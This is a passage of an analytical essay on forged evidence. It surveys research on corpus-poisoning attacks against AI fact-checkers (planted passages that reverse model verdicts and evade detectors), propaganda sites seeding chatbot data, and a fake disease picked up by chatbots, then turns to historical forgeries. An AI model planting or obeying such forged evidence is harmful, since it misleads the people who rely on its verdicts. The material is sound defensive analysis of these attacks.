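A forger is more likely to plant passages where a working fact-checker will find them. *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested such planting on 400 claims about general knowledge, science, climate and health, all of which GPT-4o had judged correctly from genuine evidence. The researchers planted passages meant to reverse each verdict, and counted a verdict of "not enough information" as a failure for the forger.

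With five planted passages per claim, 11 language models gave the false verdict 86% of the time on average when the search selected five passages. When it selected ten, at least half of them genuine, the average was 75%. A single forged passage per claim, among 5.4 million passages, misled Llama 3.3 70B on 58% of the general-knowledge claims.

The forgeries worked partly because software wrote them to fit the genuine evidence, doing some of the thinking that a forger once had to do. For the false claim that Amsterdam is not the capital of the Netherlands, flat denials did not persuade the model that Wu and colleagues used for practice, but a passage that accepted Amsterdam's constitutional title and called The Hague the de facto capital did. A forged side letter that left Ceglia's StreetFax contract unchanged would have worked in the same way.

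One defence is to have the model judge each passage separately and then count the verdicts as votes. In tests with GPT-4o, this raised the forger's success rate by 21 percentage points on average. Wu and colleagues suggest that a genuine passage often gives only part of the answer, so a model reading it alone returns "not enough information", while a forged passage settles the question by itself. With ten passages selected in the bridge example, the vote would be five for "passed", two for "failed" and three undecided. Grouping similar passages before the vote reduced the forger's success but did not prevent it.

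Detecting the forgeries from their wording worked poorly. A fake-news classifier flagged 53 of 2,000 planted passages and 2 of 2,000 genuine ones. The best of several tools for finding unusual text distinguished planted passages from genuine ones with 68% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

Wu and colleagues also tested an AI agent that wrote its own search queries and could keep searching before it decided. The agent gave the false verdict on 88% to 94% of claims when the researchers planted five passages for each. More searching did not help, because the agent searched the same contaminated collection each time.

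The models in these tests date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. Results also varied among the models tested. One forged passage cited a leaked ministry report as evidence that the sea around Tuvalu was not rising. Llama 3.3's verdict matched the forgery, while the verdicts of GPT-4o and o1-mini matched the genuine evidence. The tests also left out publishers and dates, which a human fact-checker would want to see early on. A leaked report looks much less convincing if it appears only on a week-old website.

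Research on defences has lagged behind research on attacks. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, a 2025 survey by Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, lists 53 attacks, only 13 of which had a published defence. Most of the attacks change the wording of the claim. Thirteen tamper with evidence, and two of those had a defence. Some of the attacks on evidence add no false evidence but alter genuine passages so that the search step misses them, which can turn a well-supported verdict into "not enough information". A forger can therefore overcome a larger body of genuine evidence by hiding some of it as well as by adding false evidence.

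### What the model believed before it searched

A model also retains information from its training, which could act as a record the forger cannot alter. This information gave some protection in the experiment by Wu and colleagues. When GPT-4o judged a claim correctly both with and without retrieved evidence, five planted passages reversed its verdict 52% of the time. When it had answered "not enough information" both times, the passages led it to the forger's verdict 98% of the time.

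Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, studied this conflict directly. They asked seven models about each claim several times without evidence, and treated a model as confident if it always gave the same answer. If the model was right, they showed it misleading evidence, which GPT-4o had made by altering genuine evidence. If it was wrong, they showed it accurate evidence. The table covers only confident answers.

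| Model | Right answers overturned by misleading evidence | Wrong answers corrected by accurate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28% | 41% |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% | 44% |
| Qwen3 32B | 49% | 30% |
| Phi-4 | 51% | 43% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 70% | 31% |

Only DeepSeek-V3 responded clearly more to accurate evidence than to misleading evidence. Accurate evidence may have been at a disadvantage because it came from real fact-checks, which can be long and qualified, while GPT-4o wrote the misleading evidence specifically to contradict the right answer. Claims that a model confidently gets wrong may also be harder. Size helped, at least in the Llama 3 family, where the 70-billion-parameter version was corrected more often than it was misled.

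A model's accuracy without evidence was a poor predictor of how well it resisted forgeries. Without evidence, Qwen3 32B judged 88% of the claims correctly and DeepSeek-V3 judged 64% correctly. When Sun and colleagues showed them misleading evidence on the claims they had got right, both models' accuracy fell to about 45%.

A model that ignored all retrieved evidence would be safe from forgeries, but it couldn't check news. Sun and colleagues also tested true claims about events after the models' training, using only claims that the models had initially got wrong. Accurate evidence corrected Llama 3 8B at least 95% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash less than 30% of the time. Nobody tested forged reports of new events, but a model that accepts nearly every true report will probably accept many forged ones too, because it has no information from training to check them against.

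Sun and colleagues propose judging each claim several times with and without the evidence, and ignoring the evidence if it makes the verdicts vary much more. This improved on most alternatives, but the best overall accuracy across accurate and misleading evidence was 63%, on questions where guessing gives 50%. A convincing forgery could also produce the same wrong verdict every time, in which case this method would not reject it.

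### Websites written for machines

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, appears to have tried to plant documents on a large scale. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes how a language model was built, reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, or about 10,000 a day. Its main purpose seems to have been to get its articles into the text that AI models learn from, rather than to reach human readers. Researchers call this "LLM grooming".

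NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots in early 2025 on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories about a third of the time, as Shumlianskyi (2025) reported in *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda*.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study from April 2025, disputes both the size of the problem and its cause. It put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Nearly all of those citations came in answers to questions about details mainstream outlets had not covered. The study found little evidence of successful grooming and concludes that the main problem is data voids, subjects on which reliable information is scarce. It criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones, and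 for counting some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation.

The two explanations are compatible, because a data void is the best place to plant a document. A forger can also create a void by inventing an event. Genuine reports about an invented event are rare, so a fact-checker may find nothing to contradict the forgery until someone publishes a denial. An article in Lawfare describes the same pattern. When NewsGuard asked leading chatbots about the massacre in Bucha, Ukraine, which journalists had covered extensively, all except DeepSeek correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity. The chatbots did worse on events with little credible coverage.

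NewsGuard's regular audits cover false claims in the news generally, so their results don't measure the Pravda network's influence. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that leading chatbots repeated such claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the rise to chatbots declining fewer questions and gaining the ability to search the web, changes that also made them more useful. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a rate of more than 28% for January 2026, based on 10 claims and 11 chatbots.

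A more recent test, reported in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), had better results. Journalists and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. In July 2026 they put the questions to six popular chatbots with web access, which debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. The chatbots also failed to challenge a story less often than ordinary search engines did. The testers counted a search engine as failing when every relevant link on its first page repeated the story. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both.

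Current chatbots usually reach the right verdict on recent propaganda stories that NewsGuard had already fact-checked. This does not show a steady improvement since 2025, because the questions and scoring were different. NPR also cites research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

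Developers can remove known propaganda sites from training data, as the developers of TildeOpen did with the Pravda network, but a chatbot that searches the web can still find the same stories elsewhere. According to The Decoder, six of ten chatbots tested in August 2025 repeated the Pravda network's false story that the speaker of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. Perplexity, an AI search engine, cited social media posts for the story.

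### A disease that nobody has

A few documents can be enough to plant a false claim where nothing contradicts it. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly linked to computer screens. *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, in Smithsonian magazine, reports that they published two blog posts and uploaded two papers to a preprint server, where researchers post work before peer review.

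By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. Perplexity put its prevalence at one in 90,000, according to The Star's *Bixonimania* (2026). The chatbots gave some of these answers to users who had described symptoms without naming the disease.

The papers were deliberately easy to expose as fake. They included thanks to colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one contained the statement "this entire paper is made up". A chatbot could have rejected them without any outside information. Some scientists also cited the papers, apparently without reading them.

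The chatbots of 2024 were much weaker than today's, and a search for bixonimania now turns up articles about the hoax. Those articles exist because Osmanovic Thunström wanted people to find out about it. A forger with something to gain would leave out the jokes and not announce the hoax. Doctors have no reason to publish papers saying that a disease they have never heard of does not exist, so genuine evidence against it might take a long time to appear.

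### Checking a source through other sources

Professional fact-checkers can assess an unfamiliar website without judging its content, by leaving the site and looking up what others say about it. The education researchers Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew call this lateral reading. It works because a forger controls everything on a site, including the logo and the list of awards, but usually does not control what newspapers or other researchers have written about it. The site's reputation serves the same purpose as the door log in the boiler dispute.

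A fact-checker would ask who published the five forged passages about the bridge. If they come from five unknown websites, their agreement counts for little. Checking the publisher takes less work than examining each document, because one search can discredit everything a site has published. But forgers can also fabricate a reputation, for example by having their sites recommend one another. And a new site may have no reputation, which is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that its reports are false.

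AI agents with web search sometimes check sources this way, but not reliably. In the NPR test, someone asked how many people had signed a petition calling for the resignation of Taiwan's president. ChatGPT answered that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts rather than audited data. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR he values this sort of analysis. He also recommends asking a chatbot to recheck its evidence and sources, saying its second answer is usually better. If so, chatbots can assess sources better than they do unprompted.

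Other answers show chatbots treating a source's reliability separately from the verdict. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 34 answers cited Pravda sites, four of them to support the false claim. Of the other 30, only one explicitly flagged the website as a source of disinformation, and about ten presented it as one side of "conflicting reports". According to a July 2025 article quoted by Mind Matters, OpenAI's o3 could state that the Pravda network was unreliable and still cite it. Bad sources may still affect newer systems. In NPR's test, Anthropic's Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in answers that failed to debunk a story than in those that succeeded.

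None of these tests measured how often an agent looks up a source's reputation before relying on it, or how much doing so improves its verdicts. Wu and colleagues could not measure this either, because their agent had no publisher information to look up.

Checking a source's reputation also fails when a forger imitates a reputable source. NPR's test included a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in French hospitals had stayed in France illegally. Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine Le Point and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Le Point had never published the story. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that imitated the magazine's work. Looking up Le Point would have made the forgery more convincing, because the magazine is real and established. To expose the forgery, a checker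 had to find out whether the video came from Le Point.

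## When have forgeries beaten the true account, and what exposed them?

One call to Le Point would have shown that the magazine never made the video. Many famous forgeries had an equally simple weakness, and sometimes someone noticed it early. The outcome then depended on whether that person could prove it with a record the forger did not control, and whether others had already acted on the forgery.

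### A genuine letter with a forged middle

In December 1894, a French military court convicted Captain Alfred Dreyfus of passing secrets to Germany, and the army sent him to Devil's Island, off South America. The main evidence was an unsigned list of military papers offered to the Germans. In 1896 Georges Picquart, the head of army intelligence, found that another officer, Ferdinand Walsin Esterhazy, had written the list. One of Picquart's subordinates, Major Hubert-Joseph Henry, then forged a letter that seemed to prove Dreyfus guilty.

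Henry took a genuine greeting and signature from letters the Italian military attaché in Paris had sent to his German colleague, and glued in a forged middle section that named Dreyfus. He needed little more than scissors, glue and access to the army's files. Ceglia later used the same method, keeping the signed page of a real contract and replacing the other.

The genuine evidence against the letter was strong. The handwriting on the list matched Esterhazy's, and Dreyfus's family publicly accused Esterhazy in November 1897. But a military court acquitted him two months later, and the army kept Henry's letter in a secret file that the defence could not examine. In July 1898 the war minister, Godefroy Cavaignac, read the letter aloud in parliament, and the deputies voted to post his speech in every commune in France. Picquart told the prime minister the letter was forged, and the government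 had him arrested.

Cavaignac had also ordered a captain, Louis Cuignet, to go through the file. Cuignet noticed by lamplight that the ruled lines on the paper differed in colour between the middle of the letter and its ends. Henry confessed on August 30, after about an hour of questioning, and was dead in his cell by the next day, apparently by suicide. His forgery had lasted almost two years, and its physical flaw was visible only to someone holding the original.

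Even after the confession, a second court martial convicted Dreyfus in September 1899. The president soon pardoned him, but France's highest court cleared him only in 1906. For some people, proof of forgery had little bearing on whether Dreyfus was guilty. A newspaper collected more than 130,000 francs for Henry's widow, and the writer Charles Maurras praised the forgery as a feat of war.

### Released days before a vote

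On October 25, 1924, four days before a British general election, the Daily Mail published a letter supposedly from Grigory Zinoviev, the head of the Communist International in Moscow. In it, he urged British communists to prepare for revolution and welcomed the Labour government's treaties with the Soviet Union as helpful. Nobody knows what the letter cost to make. The forgers seem to have studied real Soviet documents, because its contents resembled what Zinoviev had written to other communist parties. The letter also fit what readers had heard from Conservatives, who had linked Labour with Bolshevism since 1919.

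Zinoviev issued a denial two days before the vote. He pointed out that the letterhead gave his organisation the wrong name and that the signature gave him the wrong title, and he said he had been on holiday on the date of the letter. These details could have been checked, but the denial came from the accused man and appeared in English only in December. The Foreign Office had held a copy of the letter since October 10, so officials had more than two weeks to investigate before the newspapers printed it.

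Labour lost, and many of its supporters blamed the letter. Gill Bennett, a former chief historian of the Foreign Office who investigated the affair for the government, disagrees. In Engelsberg Ideas' *The enduring mystery of the Zinoviev Letter*, she writes that the Conservatives "were always going to win" because they had reunited after splitting over free trade, and that Labour gained a million votes. Labour won some of those extra votes by standing in 87 more constituencies than before.

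The letter may have had more effect on Liberals. Alistair Lexden (2024), a Conservative historian, argues that it helped drive nervous Liberal voters to the Conservatives, who won 412 of the 615 seats while the Liberals lost 118. But the Liberals fielded over a hundred fewer candidates than in 1923, so many of their former voters had to choose another party anyway. Without the letter, the Conservatives would have missed a majority only if they had won at least 105 fewer seats, about two thirds of the 154 they gained. The letter probably enlarged their victory rather than causing it.

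Exposure came too late to affect the election. A committee of the new Conservative cabinet declared the letter genuine, and the government cancelled the Soviet treaties, which Conservatives had opposed before the letter appeared. MI5, the domestic security service, concluded that the letter was a forgery but did not say so publicly. Bennett's inquiry reported in 1999 that it was almost certainly forged and that intelligence chiefs had probably known, according to The Independent's *Official*. She could not establish who wrote it. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought the letter also harmed Labour in another way, because the party blamed foul play for its defeat and put off reforms it needed.

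Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 30, 2023, a forged audio recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová seemed to discuss buying votes. Both denied the conversation, and experts consulted by the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation. Cloning a voice from public recordings already cost very little. Slovak law restricted election coverage for 48 hours before the vote, which made it harder for news organisations to publicise the denials.

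Šimečka's party came second, about five percentage points behind Robert Fico's party. Several news reports then described this as the first election swung by a deepfake. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik questioned that account in 2024, pointing to voters' distrust of institutions, established pro-Russian messages and politicians who helped the recording spread. The gap was about 148,000 votes, so even if everyone it influenced had switched directly from Šimečka to Fico, the recording would have had to move about 74,000 people to change the order of the two parties, and nobody has measured how many it moved.

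In both elections, denials came quickly, but voters had little independent evidence to judge them by. A fake recording of a private conversation that never took place is especially hard to disprove because there is no genuine recording to compare it with.

### Sixty diaries and a few pages from Niger

Spending more on a forgery does not necessarily delay its exposure. In April 1983 the West German magazine Stern announced that it had Adolf Hitler's diaries, for which it had paid more than nine million marks. Konrad Kujau, a dealer in Nazi memorabilia, had forged the roughly 60 volumes by hand. Stern's reporter had been buying them for about two years, and the magazine had limited outside examination to protect its exclusive.

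Stern had handwriting experts compare the Hitler diaries with other documents attributed to Hitler, and they found that the writing matched. But Kujau, who forged the diaries, had also forged some of those documents, so a match with them was no evidence that the diaries were genuine.

West Germany's Federal Archives exposed the Hitler diaries as forgeries on May 6, 1983, less than two weeks after Stern presented them to the press. The paper contained a whitening agent that manufacturers did not use until after the war. The forger, Konrad Kujau, had also copied passages from a published collection of Hitler's speeches, including its mistakes. Each volume gave examiners more paper to test and more text to compare. Stern lost money and its reputation, and Kujau and Stern's reporter went to prison, but historians did not have time to rewrite much based on the diaries.

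The documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were much shorter and cruder, and did more damage. In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service sent the United States reports that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq uranium, including what the service called the verbatim text of the agreement. An Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome copies of the documents behind these reports on October 9, 2002.

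A State Department analyst was suspicious at once. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Yellowcake to 'Plamegate'*, the documents bore an odd stamp. A companion paper claimed that Iraq and Iran, which were enemies, were using Niger's embassy in Rome to plan a joint military campaign against world powers. The department warned other agencies that it doubted the documents, but the CIA didn't examine them. The agency's staff in Rome hadn't kept copies because they assumed the U.S. embassy would send the documents to Washington through the State Department.

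In 2005 a US commission on intelligence failures listed the errors that an examination of the documents would have found. The letterheads were faulty, the signatures were forged and officials had the wrong titles. A reader could have found two more errors without laboratory tests. One document referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday, and the supposed agreement relied on an outdated law.

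Meanwhile, claims about African uranium appeared in speeches and official papers. On January 28, 2003, President Bush told Congress that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought uranium from Africa. A week later, the United States gave the documents to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors. According to the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, the agency compared their form, contents and signatures with those of genuine correspondence from Niger's government and concluded that the documents were not authentic.

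On March 3, the inspectors told American diplomats that the documents were forged, 27 days after receiving them. The United States had held the documents for 145 days by then. The CIA accepted the finding on March 11 in *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), and the invasion of Iraq began on March 19. The CIA did not withdraw its original reports until April.

France's apparent confirmation relied on the same forged documents. France told American officials in November 2002 that it had information on an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium and believed it. The Americans learned of the French reliance on the forgeries the following March, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*. Britain maintained that it had separate and reliable intelligence, which it never published.

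These forgeries were only part of the American government's case for war, which also relied on claims about aluminium tubes and biological weapons. The invasion went ahead even though inspectors had publicly reported on March 7 that Iraq had no active nuclear programme. The claims about biological weapons had a similar weakness, since the commission found that they came mostly from one Iraqi informant, codenamed Curveball, whose debriefings produced almost 100 reports. Another informant seemed to support him, but American officials had been told in May 2002 that this second man was a fabricator. The warning had little effect because nobody withdrew his original report from the files, and analysts used it again from July.

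In the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003), the inspectors wrote that the forgery of these documents did not show that Iraq had never tried to import uranium. It only removed the evidence for this particular deal. American investigators later carried out a separate and much larger search in Iraq and found no evidence of such attempts since 1991.

### Patients nobody could trace

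Fabricated research data can affect decisions in the same way, and readers usually see only summaries of it. In May 2020 The Lancet published a study reporting that, among 96,032 hospital patients with COVID-19, those given the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine died more often. The data came from Surgisphere, a small American company that said it had records from 671 hospitals on six continents. Three days later, the World Health Organization announced that it had paused its own trial of hydroxychloroquine.

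The size of the supposed database made the study influential and also helped expose it. The study listed 73 deaths in Australian hospitals by April 21, when the whole country had recorded only 67. Surgisphere said it had assigned an Asian hospital to Australia by mistake. More than a hundred researchers signed an open letter asking about this and other oddities, and Surgisphere refused to give its full data to independent reviewers. Thirteen days after publication, three of the study's four authors withdrew it because they could no longer vouch for the data. Nobody outside the company has confirmed that the hospital records existed.

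The WHO restarted its trial after nine days, but another hydroxychloroquine trial stayed suspended for weeks. On June 5, investigators from RECOVERY, a large British trial, announced that hydroxychloroquine did not help hospital patients. The Surgisphere study's conclusion that the drug was not a useful treatment was therefore correct, even though its evidence was worthless. The delay still mattered because doctors needed genuine trials to establish this.

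A smaller study took longer to expose. In November 2020, researchers in Egypt posted a trial of the antiparasitic drug ivermectin on a preprint server. They reported two deaths among 200 COVID-19 patients who received the drug and 24 among 200 who did not. In July 2021, Jack Lawrence, a master's student in London, found copied text in the paper and guessed the password to its data file, which was "1234". The file listed patients who had died before the trial began, and another researcher found blocks of patient records that seemed to be copies. The server withdrew the paper, though its lead author defended it.

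By then, other researchers had combined the trial with honest ones to estimate ivermectin's effect. Andrew Hill and colleagues had reported that the drug reduced deaths by 56%. When they repeated their analysis without trials that showed signs of fraud or a high risk of bias, the survival benefit was no longer statistically significant. Large trials later found no worthwhile benefit. Doctors had already prescribed the drug to many patients before the pooled results were corrected.

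### One false trial against five honest ones

The arithmetic of pooling explains how one study can have so much influence. Researchers usually calculate an average in which more precise trials count for more:

pooled effect = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here y is a trial's result, the logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' death rates, and w is the trial's weight, 1 divided by the variance of y. Trials with more patients and deaths have less random variation, so they get more weight.

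Suppose five honest trials of a useless drug each compare 100 treated patients with 100 others, and five patients die in every group. The first row of the table shows their pooled result. The second row adds the deaths reported in the withdrawn Egyptian trial. The third row multiplies that trial's patients and deaths by four. In the last row, a forger claims a smaller reduction of 40%, from 200 deaths to 120, with 4,000 patients in each group.

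| Trials in the average | Estimated effect on deaths | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Five honest trials, 1,000 patients | None | 42% fewer to 72% more |
| Plus a false trial, 400 patients | 27% fewer | 56% fewer to 21% more |
| Plus the same false trial, 1,600 patients | 60% fewer | 74% fewer to 38% fewer |
| Plus a modest false trial, 8,000 patients | 35% fewer | 47% fewer to 21% fewer |

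With 400 patients, the false trial shifts the average, but the combined result could still be due to chance. With 1,600, it makes the useless drug appear to prevent most deaths, although it has only 36% of the total weight. A forger can add the extra 1,200 patients by adding rows to a spreadsheet, while honest researchers need money, staff and months of work to recruit them.

The honest trials provide some protection. The false trial in the second row differs from their combined result by about 3.2 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance and should prompt someone to check its data. But the modest trial in the last row differs by only 1.7, which gives a statistician little reason to suspect it. It also has 86% of the weight, so the five honest trials barely affect the average.

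However, claiming more patients also makes a forgery easier to expose. An 8,000-patient trial needs many hospitals, and any of them might say it never took part. Surgisphere claimed to have data from so much of the world that reporters could compare its numbers with national death counts. Such a check works only if someone makes it before the false numbers enter the average.

In 2025, Reese Richardson and colleagues found that the number of suspected products of paper mills, businesses that sell fake or low-quality research papers, was doubling every 1.5 years, while the total number of scientific papers was doubling every 15 years. If 1% of papers were false at the start and both rates continued, about 12% would be false six years later. Such growth can't last forever, but it could weaken the numerical advantage of true claims well before false papers outnumber honest ones.

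Baptiste Scancar and colleagues trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of retracted paper-mill products and used it to screen 2.6 million cancer papers from 1999 to 2024. It flagged nearly 10% of them as similar to known paper-mill work. This is a rough estimate, because the model misclassified about one test paper in eleven and similar wording does not prove that data are false. Most of these papers also predate software that can write a different text each time and so avoid the repeated phrases that such screening depends on.

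Checking the underlying records exposes far more false data than reading a paper closely. John Carlisle, an editor at the medical journal *Anaesthesia*, examined 526 trials submitted to the journal between 2017 and 2020. He found false data in 67 of the 153 trials (44%) for which he had a spreadsheet with a row for each patient, but in only 6 of the 373 (2%) for which he had just the manuscript. The journal had asked for some of the spreadsheets because the trials already looked suspicious, so these figures overstate the difference. Still, someone reading only the published papers would have missed most of the problems he found.

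### Eighteen pages in a few minutes

In January 2026 a Reddit user claimed to be a software engineer at an unnamed food-delivery company. The user alleged that the company gave drivers a "desperation score" and offered less money to those who seemed most in need of work. The post received 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it had more than 36 million views on X. The journalist Casey Newton describes what happened next in Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*.

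Newton asked the poster for proof of identity and received a photograph of an Uber Eats employee badge. The next morning he received an 18-page technical paper, marked confidential, with charts, diagrams and formulas. He estimates that AI tools could produce the paper in minutes and the badge in seconds. The paper fooled him at first. For most of his career, he writes, he would have found such a document highly credible because faking it would have taken so long. Reporters had treated effort as a sign of honesty, much as employers on Freelancer.com relied on carefully written proposals.

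Outsiders had very little genuine evidence. Only the companies knew how their software set drivers' pay, and they had an obvious interest in denying the story. Pringle (2026) reports that DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, said he would fire anyone who thought such a practice was acceptable. The denials were less convincing because DoorDash had once used customers' tips to cover part of drivers' pay, and Uber had used a secret program called Greyball to avoid regulators. The forged paper mentioned Greyball, so it fitted the public record better than an entirely invented story would have.

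The paper also fitted the Reddit post too well. A real paper about a scoring system would probably cover only that system, but this one also supported the post's other accusations, including one about evading regulators. As in the receipt example, this completeness was weak evidence because forgers fill every gap. A former engineer at a ride-hailing company told Newton that companies write up narrow experiments and do not put sinister plans in writing.

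Newton then asked Google's Gemini about the badge, and it detected a hidden watermark that Google adds to images made with its own tools. Other signs did not depend on the forger's choice of software. The poster wrote much worse English in messages than in the original post and could not suggest a colleague to interview. Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated* (2026) notes that the badge said "Uber Eats", while an employee's would have said "Uber". When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the poster said goodbye and later deleted the account.

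The hoax lasted only a few days, and no company or regulator is known to have made a decision because of it. But Jones (2026), in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction*, reports that some news outlets gave the allegations credibility before journalists exposed the evidence as fake. Millions of people probably saw the post, and many may never have seen the correction. Newton also spent time on the hoax that he could have spent on a real source. Alexios Mantzarlis, who writes about digital deception, told him that reporters could now have to review credible-looking evidence on a scale that was not possible before.

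### Records, time and somebody who wants to look

The table compares the eight cases. "Held for" means the time from the forgery's first use or publication until there was strong public evidence against it, unless the entry gives another measure.

| Forgery | Decision it bore on | Held for | What exposed it | Could anyone have checked in time? | Did exposure undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
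| Henry's letter, 1896 | Whether to reopen Dreyfus's case | Almost 2 years | Lines of different colours on the paper | Only people with access to the army's file | Partly, eight years later |
| Zinoviev letter, 1924 | British election | Disputed from the start, official finding after 74 years | Wrong names and titles, later archive research | Officials could, voters could not | No |
| Hitler diaries, 1983 | Stern's purchase and publication | 2 years in private, under 2 weeks in public | Tests of the paper, copied text | Yes, but Stern limited access | Mostly, apart from the money |
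| Niger documents, 2002 | Part of the case for invading Iraq | 5 months in American hands | Comparison with genuine correspondence | Yes | No |
| Surgisphere study, 2020 | Pause of a WHO drug trial | 13 days | National death counts, refusal to share data | Yes, if the journal had demanded the data | Mostly |
| Ivermectin trial, 2020 | Treatment and pooled estimates | 8 months | Patient records | Only people with the data file | Partly |
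| Slovak recording, 2023 | Parliamentary election | About a day | Denials and analysis of the audio | Barely | Unknown |
| Delivery hoax, 2026 | News coverage | A few days | Watermark, errors, request for a name | Yes | Mostly |

The amount of genuine evidence does not explain these outcomes. Niger's government had plenty of genuine correspondence, but it helped only once someone compared it with the forgeries. Historians had enormous amounts of material on Hitler, and Kujau used some of it to write the diaries. Newton had almost no genuine evidence about how delivery companies scored their drivers, yet he exposed the hoax within days by investigating its author instead of its claim.

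Access to records better explains when forgeries were exposed. Henry's forged letter went unexposed while the army controlled the file, and the ivermectin trial went unexposed until a student opened the spreadsheet. Carlisle's results also support this explanation. They cover many more trials and compare those with available records to those without.

Time matters most when the decision has a fixed date. Voters cannot postpone an election while someone examines a letter, whereas the WHO could restart a trial. A late release can still fail. According to Platformer, Russian military intelligence leaked emails from Emmanuel Macron's campaign two days before the final vote in France's 2017 presidential election, mixing authentic emails with fakes to make the fakes more believable. Macron won by about 32 percentage points. French rules also limited coverage just before the vote, which kept the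 leak's contents out of much of the news, but a similar rule in Slovakia made it harder to publicise denials.

In the Niger case, however, there was enough time and an independent record existed. The United States had the documents for more than five times as long as the inspectors needed, but no one there had both the documents and a reason to doubt them. The inspectors' job was to test such allegations, while American analysts had already accepted the claim and saw the documents as a detail. In most of the other cases too, the people who exposed the forgery were outside the organisation that had accepted it. This matters because officials who know about a forgery may prefer to say nothing, as MI5's private verdict on the Zinoviev letter shows.

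This supports having AI systems debate an opponent, since the rules give one side a reason to look for flaws. But an opponent can find them only with access to the relevant records. Picquart had a strong motive and the right answer, and the government arrested him. An AI debater that is shown only a picture of Henry's letter might have the same reason to look for flaws and never detect the differently coloured lines.

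AI will probably help forgers avoid some of the mistakes that exposed older forgeries. Today's models can check that July 7, 2000 was a Friday, find the current version of a law and use an organisation's correct title. They can also help a reader find such mistakes quickly, but a careful forger will have run the same checks first. Checks against sources outside the forger's control, such as a government's own correspondence, a national count of deaths or a conversation with a real colleague, should stay useful for longer.

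### Forgeries nobody has found

These cases are seriously limited as evidence because the table cannot include forgeries that nobody detected, or the many crude ones that people rejected at once and forgot. Most famous forgeries were good enough to fool important people, but bad enough or important enough for someone to expose them later.

We know only about the forgeries that were exposed, which makes forgers look more careless than they are. Suppose half of 100 forgeries are careless, with a 90% chance of exposure, and half are careful, with a 10% chance. Investigators will expose 45 of the 50 careless forgeries and 5 of the 50 careful ones. Anyone who studies only the exposed cases will find that 90% were careless, compared with half of all the forgeries, and may wrongly conclude that forgers nearly always make mistakes.

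Known cases also make exposure look faster than it is, because the average time to exposure leaves out forgeries that people still believe, and these may be the ones that last longest. For example, a 1930 study that relied on official verdicts to identify forgeries would have missed the Zinoviev letter, because the only official verdict by then was that it was genuine.

Researchers can estimate how many forgeries in a collection remain undetected by having two people search it independently. If the first finds 40 forgeries and the second finds 30, including 12 that the first also found, then the first found 40% of the second person's 30. If the first also found 40% of all the forgeries, there are about 100 in total. Together they found 58, so about 42 remain. But if both look for the same kinds of mistakes, they will miss the same careful forgeries, and the true number will be higher than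 the estimate.

A better method is to plant the forgeries, so that researchers know the total from the start. Wu and colleagues did this in their test of automated fact-checkers, where a fake-news classifier missed nearly all the planted passages. Historians don't know the total for archives, courts or newspapers, and they study mainly disputes that many people cared about. Dreyfus's family, a dissenting colonel and eventually much of France demanded another look at the evidence against him. A forged receipt in a dispute over a deposit may be read by only one person, who has twenty other cases to decide that day.

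## Can authentication restore the advantage, and what happens to genuine evidence without it?

Someone with twenty other cases to decide can also make the opposite mistake and reject a genuine receipt. Once everyone knows receipts are easy to forge, a landlord can call a real one fake, leaving the tenant who kept it hardly better off than one who lost it. Legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron used the term *liar's dividend* for the benefit a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. They expected it to grow as the public learned about deepfakes. Diamantis and colleagues give an example from the 2024 US election, when Donald Trump falsely claimed that photographs of a huge crowd at a Kamala Harris rally were fake.

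### Politicians who cried fake

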